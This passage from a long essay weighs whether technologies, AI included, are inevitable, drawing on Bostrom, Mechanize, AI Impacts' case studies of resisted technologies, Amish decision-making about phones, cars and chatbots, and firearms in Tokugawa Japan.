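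Bostrom argues mainly from general scientific progress rather than from rivalry. Even if scientists neglect a line of research for a long time, better instruments and understanding keep making it easier, until even a tiny effort would succeed. Scientists may also reach the same capability by another route. Funding decisions therefore affect when people obtain a capability, but not whether they do.

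He named two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort would achieve it. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though other research continued. The second possibility is permanent relinquishment, so anyone who hopes for that has to reject the conjecture.

Someone with more modest hopes can accept the conjecture. Bostrom wrote that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it, and he allowed that the outcome may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and the laws in force when they do. The conjecture also has no deadline, so a society could refuse a technology for a thousand years without refuting the conjecture. This makes it hard to test and of limited use to a government deciding what to do this decade.

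### The case from Mechanize

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) presents the boldest recent version of the argument, including predictions about this century. It expects humanity to develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses now, and compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can only delay. It applies this to AI agents that replace workers entirely, which it predicts will displace AI tools that only assist workers.

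The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and they end the essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. They profit if talented people conclude that refusing to help would make no difference. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* notes that people who predict an inevitable future have long earned lecture fees and book contracts for doing so. These incentives are a reason to check the evidence piece by piece, though they don't make the argument wrong.

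The argument's first piece of evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly the same telephone. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that discoveries made only once were the exceptions that needed explaining.

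This is good evidence that a lone inventor cannot withhold an invention. Without Hall, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. But Hall and Héroult had learned much the same chemistry and wanted to supply the same market, and no government was trying to stop either of them, so their case is little evidence of what happens when many people refuse together. A list of simultaneous inventions also leaves out everything people could have invented but did not. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, gives the example of an ancient Greek geared machine for tracking the heavens. Nobody built anything of similar complexity for well over a thousand years.

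Barnett and colleagues next infer from parallels between isolated societies that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, monumental stone buildings, tax officials and standing armies.

The parallels are real but selective. Drago replies that the peoples of Mexico knew the wheel and put it on toys, yet never used it for transport. Some historians attribute this to a lack of animals to pull carts. Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. The llama example is weaker, since a cart is of little use on a steep mountain path.

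The inference also depends on how broadly one describes a technology. Most large states kept records, but the Incas kept theirs on knotted cords. *No True Scotland*, an essay on the history of technology, adds the case of Cahokia, a large hierarchical society in North America that had no writing. It warns that if only societies with stone monuments and a bureaucracy count as civilisations, all civilisations will appear to have converged on those features. It also warns that durable things are overrepresented in the historical record. In the second century the Kushans built wooden towers at least 400 feet high in what is now Peshawar, but few people have heard of them because they burned down.

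The Spanish conquest of the Aztecs, which began in 1519, supports Dafoe better than it supports the idea of a fixed path. The Spanish had steel, horses, guns and ocean-going ships, which the Aztecs lacked. By 1521 Cortés and his many local allies, helped by smallpox, had taken the Aztec capital. The two societies had evidently developed along different lines for thousands of years in isolation, and the differences became disastrous for the Aztecs once they met the Spanish. A society's chances of going its own way therefore depend partly on whether a stronger rival can reach it.

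### When restraint works

Barnett and colleagues recognise that people have held some technologies back. They argue that restraint succeeds where there is a good substitute, as coal and gas were for countries that limited nuclear power. It can also succeed for a time where the advantage is slow to arrive, as they think it would be with human cloning. They say that attempts to prevent a technology's development will fail if it offers a quick and overwhelming advantage that nothing else can supply.

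This is the most useful part of their case, because it predicts which refusals will last. Their examples of failure fit it less well than they suppose. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printing but failed to stop Protestantism. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machines, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but the software spread over the internet anyway. None of these governments gave up the technology itself. Catholic kings had their own printers, British mills ran on the machines, and American agencies used encryption. The examples show that it is hard to keep a useful technology from others, which is different from choosing not to use it.

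Governments can also help create a substitute. Drago describes how they subsidised solar and wind power for decades while it was too expensive to compete with coal. Renewables now supply about a third of the world's electricity (Drago says close to half) and are often the cheapest choice for a new power station. Dafoe lists substitutes among the ways to change the course of technology, along with introducing safety devices earlier, as could have happened with the seat belt. He doubts that people can often do this, because they would have to find two workable paths that the market has missed and then predict which has the better consequences. Solar power met those requirements unusually well, since engineers knew that panels worked and scientists had already identified the harm from coal.

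Drago also objects that the position is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always say that a technology people have resisted was never decisive. The objection is fair unless they estimate a technology's advantage beforehand and say how long a delay in adoption would count against them. Barnett and colleagues do neither, though they concede that one generation without human cloning proves little either way. Drago also has a commercial interest as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which builds AI models that work for individual users.

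### Twenty actors who could go ahead

Restraint is difficult even when nearly everybody favours it. Suppose that 20 governments or companies could each develop a dangerous technology, and that each has a 95 per cent chance of abstaining in a given year. If they decide independently, the probability that all 20 abstain is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, which leaves a 64 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead that year.

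The result changes a great deal with the assumptions. The table also supposes that each year is independent of the last.

| Capable actors | Yearly chance that each abstains | All abstain for one year | All abstain for ten years | Average wait for the first to go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 36% | less than 0.01% | 1.6 years |
| 3 | 95% | 86% | 21% | 7 years |
| 20 | 99% | 82% | 13% | 5.5 years |
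| 3 | 99% | 97% | 74% | 34 years |
| 20 | 99.9% | 98% | 82% | 50 years |

Restraint is easier when few actors can develop a technology, for example because it needs rare materials or a very large factory. This advantage tends to shrink because, as Bostrom observed, general progress makes a neglected technology easier to develop. An agreement among three actors may later have to hold among twenty.

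Monitoring and penalties raise the chance that each actor abstains. A company might gain $10 billion by breaking a ban and keep the money even if inspectors caught it. If inspectors catch half of all offenders, the fine must exceed $20 billion for the company to lose money on average. Inspections that find nothing can also reassure governments that would go ahead only out of fear that a rival had secretly started.

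Shared fears matter because they make the decisions less independent. Suppose that in nine years out of ten the technology terrifies everyone, and each of the 20 actors abstains with probability 0.995. In the tenth year the fear has faded, and each abstains with probability 0.545. The average probability of abstaining is still 0.95, but the chance that all of them abstain in a randomly chosen year rises from 36 to about 81 per cent. In the tenth year, however, restraint is almost certain to fail, and several actors will probably go ahead at once.

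The calculation covers only whether somebody goes ahead. Whether the others must follow depends on Dafoe's conditions. A country can ignore a neighbour that clones a racehorse, but it can't easily ignore one that builds a new kind of missile.

### Joy, Kurzweil and how much to give up

In April 2000 *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy had read a passage about people drifting into dependence on machines in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He found it persuasive before he learned that Kaczynski had written it. One of Kaczynski's bombs had badly injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist.

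Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines from individual molecules) and robotics. The products of all three might copy themselves, so the damage from one mistake or attack could spread without limit. A nuclear weapon requires scarce material and a large organisation, but Joy feared that small groups would need only knowledge to misuse the new technologies. He called for relinquishment, meaning limits on developing the most dangerous technologies and even on pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. He wanted inspections to verify it, and a code of conduct under which scientists would refuse to work on weapons of mass destruction. He cited as a precedent the American decision to give up biological weapons, which President Nixon announced in 1969.

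Joy himself says that a great many people would be able to misuse these technologies, and the table shows how poorly restraint works when many people must exercise it. His precedent is also less encouraging than it looks, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme.

Kurzweil shared many of Joy's fears but thought giving up whole fields would be a mistake. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he argued that doing so would deprive sick and poor people of the benefits, that only a totalitarian state could enforce it, and that it would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would carry on. He favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers give up particular dangerous applications and continue with the rest. For example, he supported a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology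 group, that engineers should not build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

A narrow ban is easier to keep because the people who follow it give up less. An engineer who may not build a self-copying machine can still build a factory that makes useful machines. But the line is hard to draw, because the same knowledge often has both permitted and banned uses. Joy and Kurzweil wrote together about one such case in *The New York Times* in October 2005, saying it had been extremely foolish to publish the genome of the influenza virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. By then the sequence was already in a public database, and nobody could undo its release.

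### Temptations that people resisted

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for technologies that people passed up despite strong incentives. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines a resisted temptation as a case in which an actor might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of downsides that would not directly affect that actor, so a company that drops an unprofitable product does not count.

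AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials as cases the group has investigated, along with many it has not, from airships to landmines. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching the literature, then choose promising ones and record how much value people gave up and why. Because the researchers look for successful restraint, their collection cannot show how often restraint succeeds. But even one sound case would refute the claim that people never resist a large incentive.

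Geoengineering is deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate. The researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied a version that would spray fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight. No country has tried it, although AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century.

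According to the case study, opponents have stopped geoengineering mainly by stopping research. Until 2006, a taboo kept the number of scientific papers to one or two a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel-winning atmospheric chemist, published an essay in favour of studying the idea, and by 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year. But neither of the two outdoor experiments that researchers had tried to carry out since 2010 went ahead. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, public agencies seldom funded it, and environmental groups campaigned against specific tests, sometimes together with indigenous peoples. Large countries were unwilling to use geoengineering without experiments to measure its risks, so blocking the experiments also blocked the technology.

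A defender of the competition argument can reasonably reply that the great benefits of spraying lie decades away and would go to the whole world, while whoever acts first pays for it and takes the blame. AI Impacts finds that dikes would cost a single coastal city about the same as spraying or less, and the gain for an oil company looks marginal. It estimates the net gain for large countries at around $10 billion a year, a small sum for a great power. Heninger also judges the risks of spraying to be much smaller than those of unchecked climate change, but many climate scientists disagree. If they are right, the restraint was ordinary prudence. Spraying could also lead to takeover by dependence, because a world that relied on the particles would risk rapid warming if it stopped.

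Restraint on geoengineering may already be weakening. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) reports that people increasingly present the technology as a possible emergency remedy. In 2025 ARIA, a British government research agency, announced funding for small outdoor experiments. It also funds work on how to govern the technology, including part of the research time for Möller and Young's *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*.

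In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them, instead of waiting for them to catch the disease by chance. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that such trials could have brought covid vaccines more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives. Yet nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until regulators had already approved several.

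The main obstacle was medical ethics, which review boards enforce. AI Impacts adds that people blame a board if a volunteer dies in a trial it approved, but not for the deaths that a faster trial would have prevented. Scientists had run at least 60 challenge trials with other diseases between 1970 and 2018, so the method was acceptable in some circumstances, but it was harder to justify for a new and sometimes fatal disease with no reliable cure.

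Challenge trials are a better counterexample than geoengineering because the benefit would have come within months. Governments were also competing to get a vaccine first. Russia was willing to break with normal practice, approving its own vaccine in August 2020 before large trials had begun, but it did not use challenge trials either. Still, governments had a slower substitute in ordinary trials, and it is not clear how much time challenge trials would have saved. Regulators would still have wanted safety data from thousands of people, and factories could not at first make enough doses.

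The estimates of value are the weakest part of the project. For covid challenge trials, AI Impacts gives a loss of $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives on one page, but "billions or trillions of dollars" and many thousands of lives on another. More importantly, these are mostly losses to society, whereas the temptation to adopt a technology depends on what the decision-maker could gain. Pfizer would not have earned trillions by selling its vaccine a month earlier. AI Impacts admits that the temptation in its cases might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion, and calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance. It expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily.

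These cases therefore show that a large benefit to society is not enough to make adoption inevitable. They do not refute the narrower claim that people rarely forgo a technology when a single actor can quickly gain a great deal from it and has no substitute.

### Small groups and long delays

Some critics of Mechanize think the argument underrates individuals. *Human agency at stake*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises a reply by its author's colleague. The colleague holds that influence over history follows a power law, meaning that a very small number of people and moments account for most of what happens, and that the outcomes of technology diverge as a result. Stanislav Petrov is a well-known example. In September 1983, as a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre, he correctly judged that a report of incoming American missiles was a false alarm.

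Petrov may have prevented a nuclear war, but he had no say in whether his country owned nuclear weapons. His case is evidence that individuals can change how a technology is used, but much weaker evidence that they can stop its adoption. Crutzen's essay is more relevant to adoption. Crutzen, a respected scientist, changed the direction of a small field within three years, although he made the technology more likely. A few campaigners later held the field back by stopping particular experiments. Individuals probably have the most influence while a field is small, before thousands of people have built careers in it.

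Others accept most of the determinist picture but still think that choices matter. *Water Above the Ocean*, written by a self-described technodeterminist, points out that plenty of the world's water is not in the sea. Some sits in mountain lakes, and some has been ice for a million years. The author also argues that how an outcome comes about matters. Britain was bound to lose its empire, in the author's view, but Canada and Australia left it slowly and peacefully, while the end of British rule in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

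Barnett and colleagues themselves accept that people can delay a technology, and a delay may be worthwhile. In the table, raising each actor's yearly chance of abstaining from 95 to 99.9 per cent postpones the first adoption by almost half a century on average. That is long enough to write laws, develop a substitute or discover that the danger was exaggerated. *Water Above the Ocean* concedes that delay can also cause deaths, and predicts that campaigns to hold back self-driving cars will mainly lead to more deaths on the road.

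## The Amish: deciding technology by technology

The Amish have refused to own cars for about a century while living among people who drive them. About 421,200 Amish lived in the United States and Canada in June 2026, 32 per cent more than in 2017, according to the Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026). Their growth is evidence against the view that competition punishes every group that refuses a technology like the car.

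The Amish use some modern technology. Many Amish workshops run modern power tools on diesel generators, and some Amish homes have solar panels. Each congregation makes its own rules, so one may allow a technology that another forbids, and no central body settles these differences.

### How a district decides

An Amish congregation, known as a church district, usually consists of 20 to 40 households that live near one another. A bishop, two ministers and a deacon, all men, typically lead it. Its agreed rules make up the Ordnung, a mostly unwritten code that covers dress, conduct and technology. Members review the Ordnung twice a year, before each communion service, and every baptised man and woman has an equal vote.

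The historian Steven Nolt explains in *You hold the whole world in your hand* that an Amish district cares less about how efficient a device is than about whether it would let people manage without one another. This is why most districts refuse electricity from the public grid but allow it from other sources. A house with sockets in every room is ready for any appliance, so connecting to the grid brings a family closer to accepting television before anyone has discussed it. The Amish prefer to judge the appliance first and then find power for it, such as a battery for a clock or propane for a refrigerator. They are also strictest about technology around children. Most Amish schools have a clock, a stove and a hand pump, while a builder on a distant site may use tools that his church would not allow in a workshop at home.

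Most decisions begin informally, when somebody starts using a new device, often for work, that no existing rule clearly covers. Neighbours watch, talk and note what nearby districts are doing. After some months or years, the device may become accepted custom, or the church may ask its users to give it up. The formal review before communion mostly reaffirms old rules, so people can still experiment with what those rules leave open. For example, a district may reaffirm a ban on telephones in the house without saying how far from the house a telephone must be.

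The Amish also watch what a technology does to outsiders. An Amish publisher warned in 1992 that cars had led members of American families to live separate lives. A speaker quoted in No Tech Magazine's *What's the Amish community's stance on cars?* (2011) says that the Beachy Amish, a related group, lost most of their young people after accepting the car. The speaker gives no figures, so this is better evidence of what people fear than of what cars do. Still, waiting eases the Collingridge dilemma because the Amish can study a device's effects on other Americans before coming to rely on it themselves. This works only because other people adopt the device first.

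Accounts differ on how much power bishops have. Nolt wrote in 2015 that bishops cannot make decisions for the church, but they control the agenda of members' meetings and can therefore delay a change or quietly overlook one. The Star's *What we can learn from the Amish*, a 2025 report drawing on an interview with Nolt, says that any member can propose a technology, that the members vote after a trial, and that the bishop can veto the result. White (2023), in *Lindsay Ems, Virtually Amish*, describes senior church officials debating a technology before they put it to the members. These accounts may differ less than they appear to, because a bishop who can keep a question off the agenda has little need for a veto.

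A bishop can also lose a dispute over technology. In *Amish Workarounds*, Ems (2014) recounts a case from an earlier study. In the 1980s, most members of a northern Indiana settlement wanted kerosene refrigerators, but some church leaders objected. The community ousted one conservative bishop, and a small group moved to southern Michigan to live without the refrigerators.

Ministers put pressure on members who keep breaking a rule. Those who refuse to stop face excommunication and usually shunning, in which other members limit their dealings with them. Christianity Today reported in 2007 that bishops traditionally "clean house" before communion. A church can also refuse to admit someone. Eli Yoder told Richland Source that he was about to be baptised at 18 when he was caught riding a bicycle, which his church forbade. The elders and the bishop cancelled the ceremony, and he left the Amish.

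### The telephone and the car

Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had telephones in their homes in the early 1900s. Gossip over the lines led to quarrels, and in 1910 the families disconnected the telephones, despite knowing they were useful. The church had concluded that people talking by telephone miss what they would learn from each other's faces, posture and silences.

They soon found they still needed to make some calls. Groups of families put up shared telephone booths at the ends of farm lanes, and over the decades business owners moved their telephones closer to their shops. Some owners still advertise a half hour in the early morning as the best time to call, because they stand beside an outdoor telephone then. The rule has lasted for more than a century in this altered form, which lets a household call a doctor but keeps calls from interrupting supper.

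Most Amish churches forbid members to own or drive a car but let them hire a driver. The rule makes more sense as a limit on how often people travel than as hypocrisy, which outsiders often call it. A passenger has to arrange and pay for each trip, while an owner can leave at any moment. One bishop told Nolt that a horse gets tired and then "you have to stop". Since most errands must be within reach of a horse, settlements also keep the nearby shops and relatives that car-dependent suburbs have lost.

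The Old Order Mennonites, a separate church with similar customs, provide a rough comparison. In 1927 half the congregation at Groffdale, Pennsylvania, refused communion wine from a bishop who had endorsed the car. About fifty dissenters founded a horse-and-buggy church. According to Penn State University Press, which published a history of the group, the church had grown to 16,000 people about eighty years later and typically kept at least 95 per cent of its young people. The group grew without the car, but large families account for much of that growth.

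### Inconvenience as a design feature

In the early 1990s Amish builders began carrying mobile phones because the new housing estates where they worked had no telephone lines yet. Many churches might have accepted a mobile phone that only made calls. But phones gained text messaging, cameras and, after 2007, fast internet access. A device that people had brought home from work now gave access to much of what the Amish had kept out by refusing television.

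One Indiana settlement responded with the black-box phone, an ordinary desk telephone attached to a box that connects it to the mobile network. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Lindsay Ems describes seeing one during her fieldwork there. About 100 building crews left the settlement every day and needed to make calls, but several ministers wanted members to give up mobile phones, fearing that private messages would encourage affairs and that smartphones would bring in pornography. The black-box phone draws power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter and cannot send texts or reach the internet. The crew shares it, and everyone nearby can hear the conversation. Nolt came across similar boxes in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania, in districts where members had given up their mobile phones in exchange for them.

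The black-box phone is a substitute that the Amish arranged for themselves. It gives a crew the calls it needs and leaves out what the ministers feared. It is deliberately bulky, which makes each use slightly inconvenient. A foreman will still fetch it to order timber, but probably not out of boredom.

Other arrangements work the same way. A furniture maker in Ems's study receives his customers' emails as faxes and answers them without using the internet. Amos, a church leader with shares in several businesses, relies on non-Amish people for tasks such as building websites. He told Ems that this makes it harder for him to misuse the technology, just as his plain clothes make it harder to walk into places where he should not be.

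The plain computer is the most ambitious of these designs, and its history is less reassuring. Allen Hoover, an Old Order Mennonite who repairs woodworking machinery in Lancaster County, has sold it since 2004. It has programs for writing, spreadsheets, technical drawing and accounts, but no internet connection, games or music. Hoover wanted every unit to be identical because, as he explained in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This Plain businessman started a computer service for the Amish* (2026), fifty personal computers in fifty homes become fifty different systems, and children will find uses for them their parents never imagined.

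Hoover guesses that he sells 400 of his computers a year. Some communities banned the machine because it was too much like an ordinary computer. More often, he says, a community accepted it and then wanted more programs than he would allow, so its members built their own machines and eventually started using the internet. A restricted device can therefore prepare people to use an unrestricted one. Hoover still defends the computer, because without it more of his people might have to take jobs in large factories, which he thinks would change them more than the computer does. He concedes that he probably should have asked the church for permission.

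These limits cost money. Amos and his five Amish partners once lost $200,000 because their shop had no proper stock records and they had priced goods too low. They then installed a computerised till with its internet connection disabled, though they were not sure this was right religiously. The owner of an Amish delicatessen told Michigan Public (2013) that he would love accounting software, but he keeps his books with pencil and paper.

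The electric bicycle, by contrast, makes travel easier. E-bikes have become common in Holmes County, Ohio, the second-largest Amish settlement, although some churches elsewhere still forbid even ordinary bicycles. An e-bike lets a person work or shop farther from home without hiring a driver. It is impractical for taking a large family to church, however, so families still need buggies. Anyone can also see who is riding an e-bike.

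### What Ems's interviews can show

Ems spent a total of three years studying two Amish settlements in Indiana and interviewed about 30 people she calls "thought leaders", including ministers and business owners. She also read the trade paper in which Amish firms advertise products like the plain computer. She concludes that the Amish keep technology at the margins of their lives, partly by setting formal rules and partly by teaching its proper use and treating restraint as a mark of being Amish.

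She also repeatedly met people who owned a mobile phone although their church forbade it. One was a minister, whom she calls Noah, with a smartphone and a Facebook account. Noah thought that how a person uses a technology matters more than whether he uses it. In her earlier study of five church leaders in northern Indiana, four had mobile phones, and she noticed a phone charger beside one couple's bed.

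Ems does not regard this as cheating. She argues that members adapt tools to their needs in conversation with their families and churches, and that keeping phones out of sight shows respect for shared values. David Weaver-Zercher, a historian of American religion who reviewed her book in Anabaptist World's *Tech-savvy Amish*, found this a little generous. He compared it to being told that his son respects his values because the boy breaks the rules only when nobody is looking. He describes an unspoken deal in which ministers preach against phones and computers but seldom act against business owners who use them discreetly.

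Interviews with 30 leading members can show how leaders justify their choices and which devices they have invented, but not how many people own forbidden phones or what they do with them. Ems's sample probably leans towards people who know the outside world well and are willing to discuss technology with a university researcher. White regrets the lack of women and young people, and Ems acknowledges in her book that she spoke mainly to men. The lack of young people matters because teenagers are the group most likely to have smartphones.

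### Smartphones and chatbots

Enforcement has always depended on visibility. Nobody can hide a car from the neighbours for long, but a smartphone fits in a pocket. In 2014, an Amish businessman who had given up his own mobile phone argued to young people in Lancaster County that the church decides together because individuals cannot choose well alone, and that an internet phone makes the choice private. On his view, the smartphone weakens the process the Amish would use to decide about it.

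Reporting from Lancaster County suggests he had reason to worry. Anna Ruth Lapp, an Amish mother, told The Star in 2025 that she had confiscated her teenagers' smartphone and they bought another. Church rules do not yet bind them, because the Amish baptise only people old enough to choose. Another parent lets his 20-year-old son keep a smartphone as long as it stays out of the house. Hoover said in January 2026 that the Amish in the county had found loopholes that let them have smartphones, and he expected "a big split". Several new church factions have already formed there, some much more progressive than others, according to *The Amish Now Live In Mexico* (2026) on the blog Amish America.

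Splitting is one way for the Amish to keep their rules, since each side can live by a standard its members accept. Splits also complicate the population figures, because the Young Center counts only horse-and-buggy groups. A faction that adopted the car would drop out of the count, and the remaining Amish would look as steadfast as before.

Artificial intelligence reached the Amish before most of their churches had decided whether to allow smartphones. Erik German reported on it from Holmes County in New York Magazine's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026). Daniel Wengerd, a minister, had used a chatbot to help write a Valentine's note to his wife, who noticed that it did not sound like him. His congregation bans smartphones and social media but allows flip phones, e-bikes and filtered internet access. Lewis Wengerd, 21, needed to research an excavator for his employer but had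 no computer at hand, so he used his flip phone to call 1-800-CHATGPT, which connects callers to a voice version of ChatGPT.

The call broke no rule about devices. A ban on smartphones keeps out the internet only as long as ordinary telephones connect people only to other people. Ems suggested in 2014 that the Amish way of making rules suits technologies with few functions and might need revision once devices could do many things.

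Few Amish people use AI so far. The historian Marcus Yoder, quoted in Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT*, estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have internet access and that fewer than a tenth of those have tried generative AI. If he is right, fewer than one in twenty of the county's Amish have tried it. Most of the users in German's report belong to one extended family.

Amish people who use AI keep it almost entirely at work. Futurism's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* quotes a passage in which John Wengerd, who is 19, says that he cannot lie in bed asking a chatbot questions, and that at home he rides a horse or feeds chickens. He can stop using the chatbot, so by that test it is still a tool for him. It is less clear that business technology as a whole passes the same test. Ian Wengerd, whose metalworking firm employs about 30 people, said that he would have to close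 if he had only a fax machine and voicemail. His church could still order him to give up the internet, but 30 people might lose their jobs, which is how takeover by dependence usually begins.

A religious group with a central authority can act faster. In February 2026 the rabbis of the Gur Hasidim, a strictly Orthodox Jewish group, forbade their followers to converse with AI by telephone, computer or any other means, even for work. According to Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence*, they still allow supervised use of some tools that only produce an output, such as a picture. The decree banned the kind of telephone access to AI that Lewis Wengerd used, but it also ruled out the kind of local trial that might show an Amish district that a particular use does no harm.

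### Do the Amish choose freely?

At least 85 per cent of Amish children join the church as adults, according to the Young Center. Families have five or more children on average, and hardly anyone joins from outside. Amish America reported that two demographers found only 154 converts in nearly a century. *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish* (Greksa and Korbin, 2002) reports that in one Ohio settlement the share of adult children who left fell from about 30 per cent among those born in the late 1920s to 5 per cent among those born in the late 1960s. By then most of the men there worked for wages, so leaving the farm had not led people to leave the church.

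High retention could mean that people like the life or that leaving is too hard. Amish children usually finish school after the eighth grade, at about 14. In 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not make Amish parents keep their children in school longer, though Justice William Douglas objected that the court should have considered the children's own wishes. Defenders of ending school early say that teenagers go on to learn a trade at work, and the many successful Amish firms suggest that they learn it well. But this training is most useful to those who stay. A young woman who wants to become a nurse has years of schooling to make up.

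Shunning makes leaving even harder. It falls mainly on people who leave after baptism, so someone who never joins can usually keep in touch with their family. The more liberal New Order Amish do not shun those who leave, but in other Amish groups, a person who joined at 19 and has doubts at 30 can still be shunned for leaving.

MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups* reports an older comparison in which fewer than 6 per cent of children left the most traditional groups, against about half in the most progressive. This may be because strict limits on technology build stronger communities. But Donald Kraybill, a leading scholar of the Amish, pointed out that strict groups also live in more secluded places, where the outside world seems more intimidating, while children in progressive groups would have less to adjust to if they left. High retention therefore does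 not by itself show that people endorse the rules.

The close ties that let a district enforce its rules can also protect people who do serious harm. In late 2026 Katie Troyer told a meeting of more than 100 Amish people in Ohio that church leaders often made things worse for sexual abuse victims who spoke out, according to WPXI's *As multiple sex abuse cases hit Amish country, women urge leaders*. An advocate who works with Amish women there said she wanted victims to be safe in their church and was not asking anyone to leave it. A district could presumably keep its telephone rules and still report crimes to the police.

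### Living inside a larger society

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, visited the Amish several times and admired them as ingenious tinkerers. But in *Lessons of Amish Hackers* (2010), he objected that their way of life depends on the industrial society around them. They buy steel, fuel and solar panels that they could not make. They are pacifists, so other people defend the country. If they had to mine their own metal and refine their own fuel, they would need the kind of heavy industry they avoid. The *Health Needs Assessment of Five Pennsylvania Plain Populations* notes that these groups also get modern medicine from outside, because their restrictions on education leave them without health care providers of their own.

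One reply is that every specialised community depends on others. A town of accountants does not mine metal either, and the Amish pay for their steel and hospital care. That answers the charge that they live at other people's expense, except perhaps on defence, where they pay taxes but do not fight. It does not show that a whole country could live as they do. Ems agrees that nobody could copy the whole Amish model. Others might still borrow the procedure, in which people agree on what they want to protect, try a device for a while and remain willing to give it up.

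Dependence on the wider society also explains why the competition that Dafoe describes has done the Amish little harm. An Amish firm without email may lose customers to a firm that has it, but no neighbour can seize Amish land, because American courts and police protect it. A sovereign state that gave up as much technology would have no such protection.

A government that protects the Amish can also make a technology hard for them to avoid. In June 2022 Mille Lacs County, Minnesota, stopped accepting building permit applications on paper. Lawyers for two Amish congregations say the county offered no alternative for months and then charged $50 for a paper form. They also say that some members built without permits and that one man went to jail. *Minnesota Amish Fight County Over Building Rules* (STL.News, 2026) confirmed the move to online applications but could not independently confirm the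 fee or the details of the criminal case. The congregations also object to parts of the building code, so paper forms alone would not end the dispute. But if more public offices offered services only online, the Amish could come to need the internet even though no church district had agreed to it.

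## Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Unlike the Amish, Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns had no larger state to protect it. The shoguns were military rulers who governed from Edo, now Tokyo, between 1603 and 1868. Many English-language writers believe that Japan gave up the gun and prospered under their rule.

The belief comes mostly from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. Perrin wrote that the Japanese mastered firearms within a few decades, made better ones than most Europeans, and then returned to the sword, spear and bow for more than two centuries. Watt (1979), summarising the book in *A Giant Step Back* for Dartmouth's alumni magazine, gave the main reason as the anger of the samurai, the warrior class, who had spent their careers learning swordsmanship and could now be shot by peasants with a little training. Kirkus Reviews (1979) admired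 the patient way guns disappeared, in Perrin's account, without any official ban.

In an afterword, Perrin argued that Japan had disproved the theory that people will inevitably use whatever they learn to do, such as altering DNA. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, suggests that the story fascinated people who dreamed of a world without nuclear weapons. Supporters of gun control later cited it as a success. David Kopel, an American gun-rights advocate, also cited it, but concluded that disarming the Japanese had required a dictatorship.

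Watt doubted from the start that a long peace in a closed feudal country could prove so much about technology. Historians of Japan object, more fundamentally, that the Japanese never gave up their guns.

### How the shoguns restricted guns

By the traditional account, Portuguese travellers brought matchlocks to the island of Tanegashima in 1543. These guns use a smouldering cord to light the powder. Cruder firearms had arrived earlier. Conlan (2003) mentions an official from the Ryukyu kingdom, now Okinawa, who startled bystanders in Kyoto by setting one off in 1466. But the matchlock arrived during a long civil war, and Japanese smiths were making copies within about two years.

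According to Perrin, one side had 10,000 gunners at the battle of Nagashino in 1575. Conlan points out that historians now distrust the traditional accounts of that battle, but there is better evidence that guns were common. At least 25 surviving documents describe gunshot wounds from 1563 to 1600. In 1600 one northern lord fielded 1,200 gunners, 850 spearmen and 200 archers.

Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who was then unifying the country, ordered a "sword hunt" in 1588. The first article of his order told villagers to hand over swords, bows, spears and firearms, but the second mentioned only swords and short swords. Enomoto, drawing on the work of Japanese historians, argues that Hideyoshi mainly wanted to stop villagers from wearing swords, so that anyone could tell a warrior from a farmer. Officials' lists of what they collected support this. In Kaga province they took 1,073 swords, 1,540 short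 swords and 160 spears, and recorded no guns.

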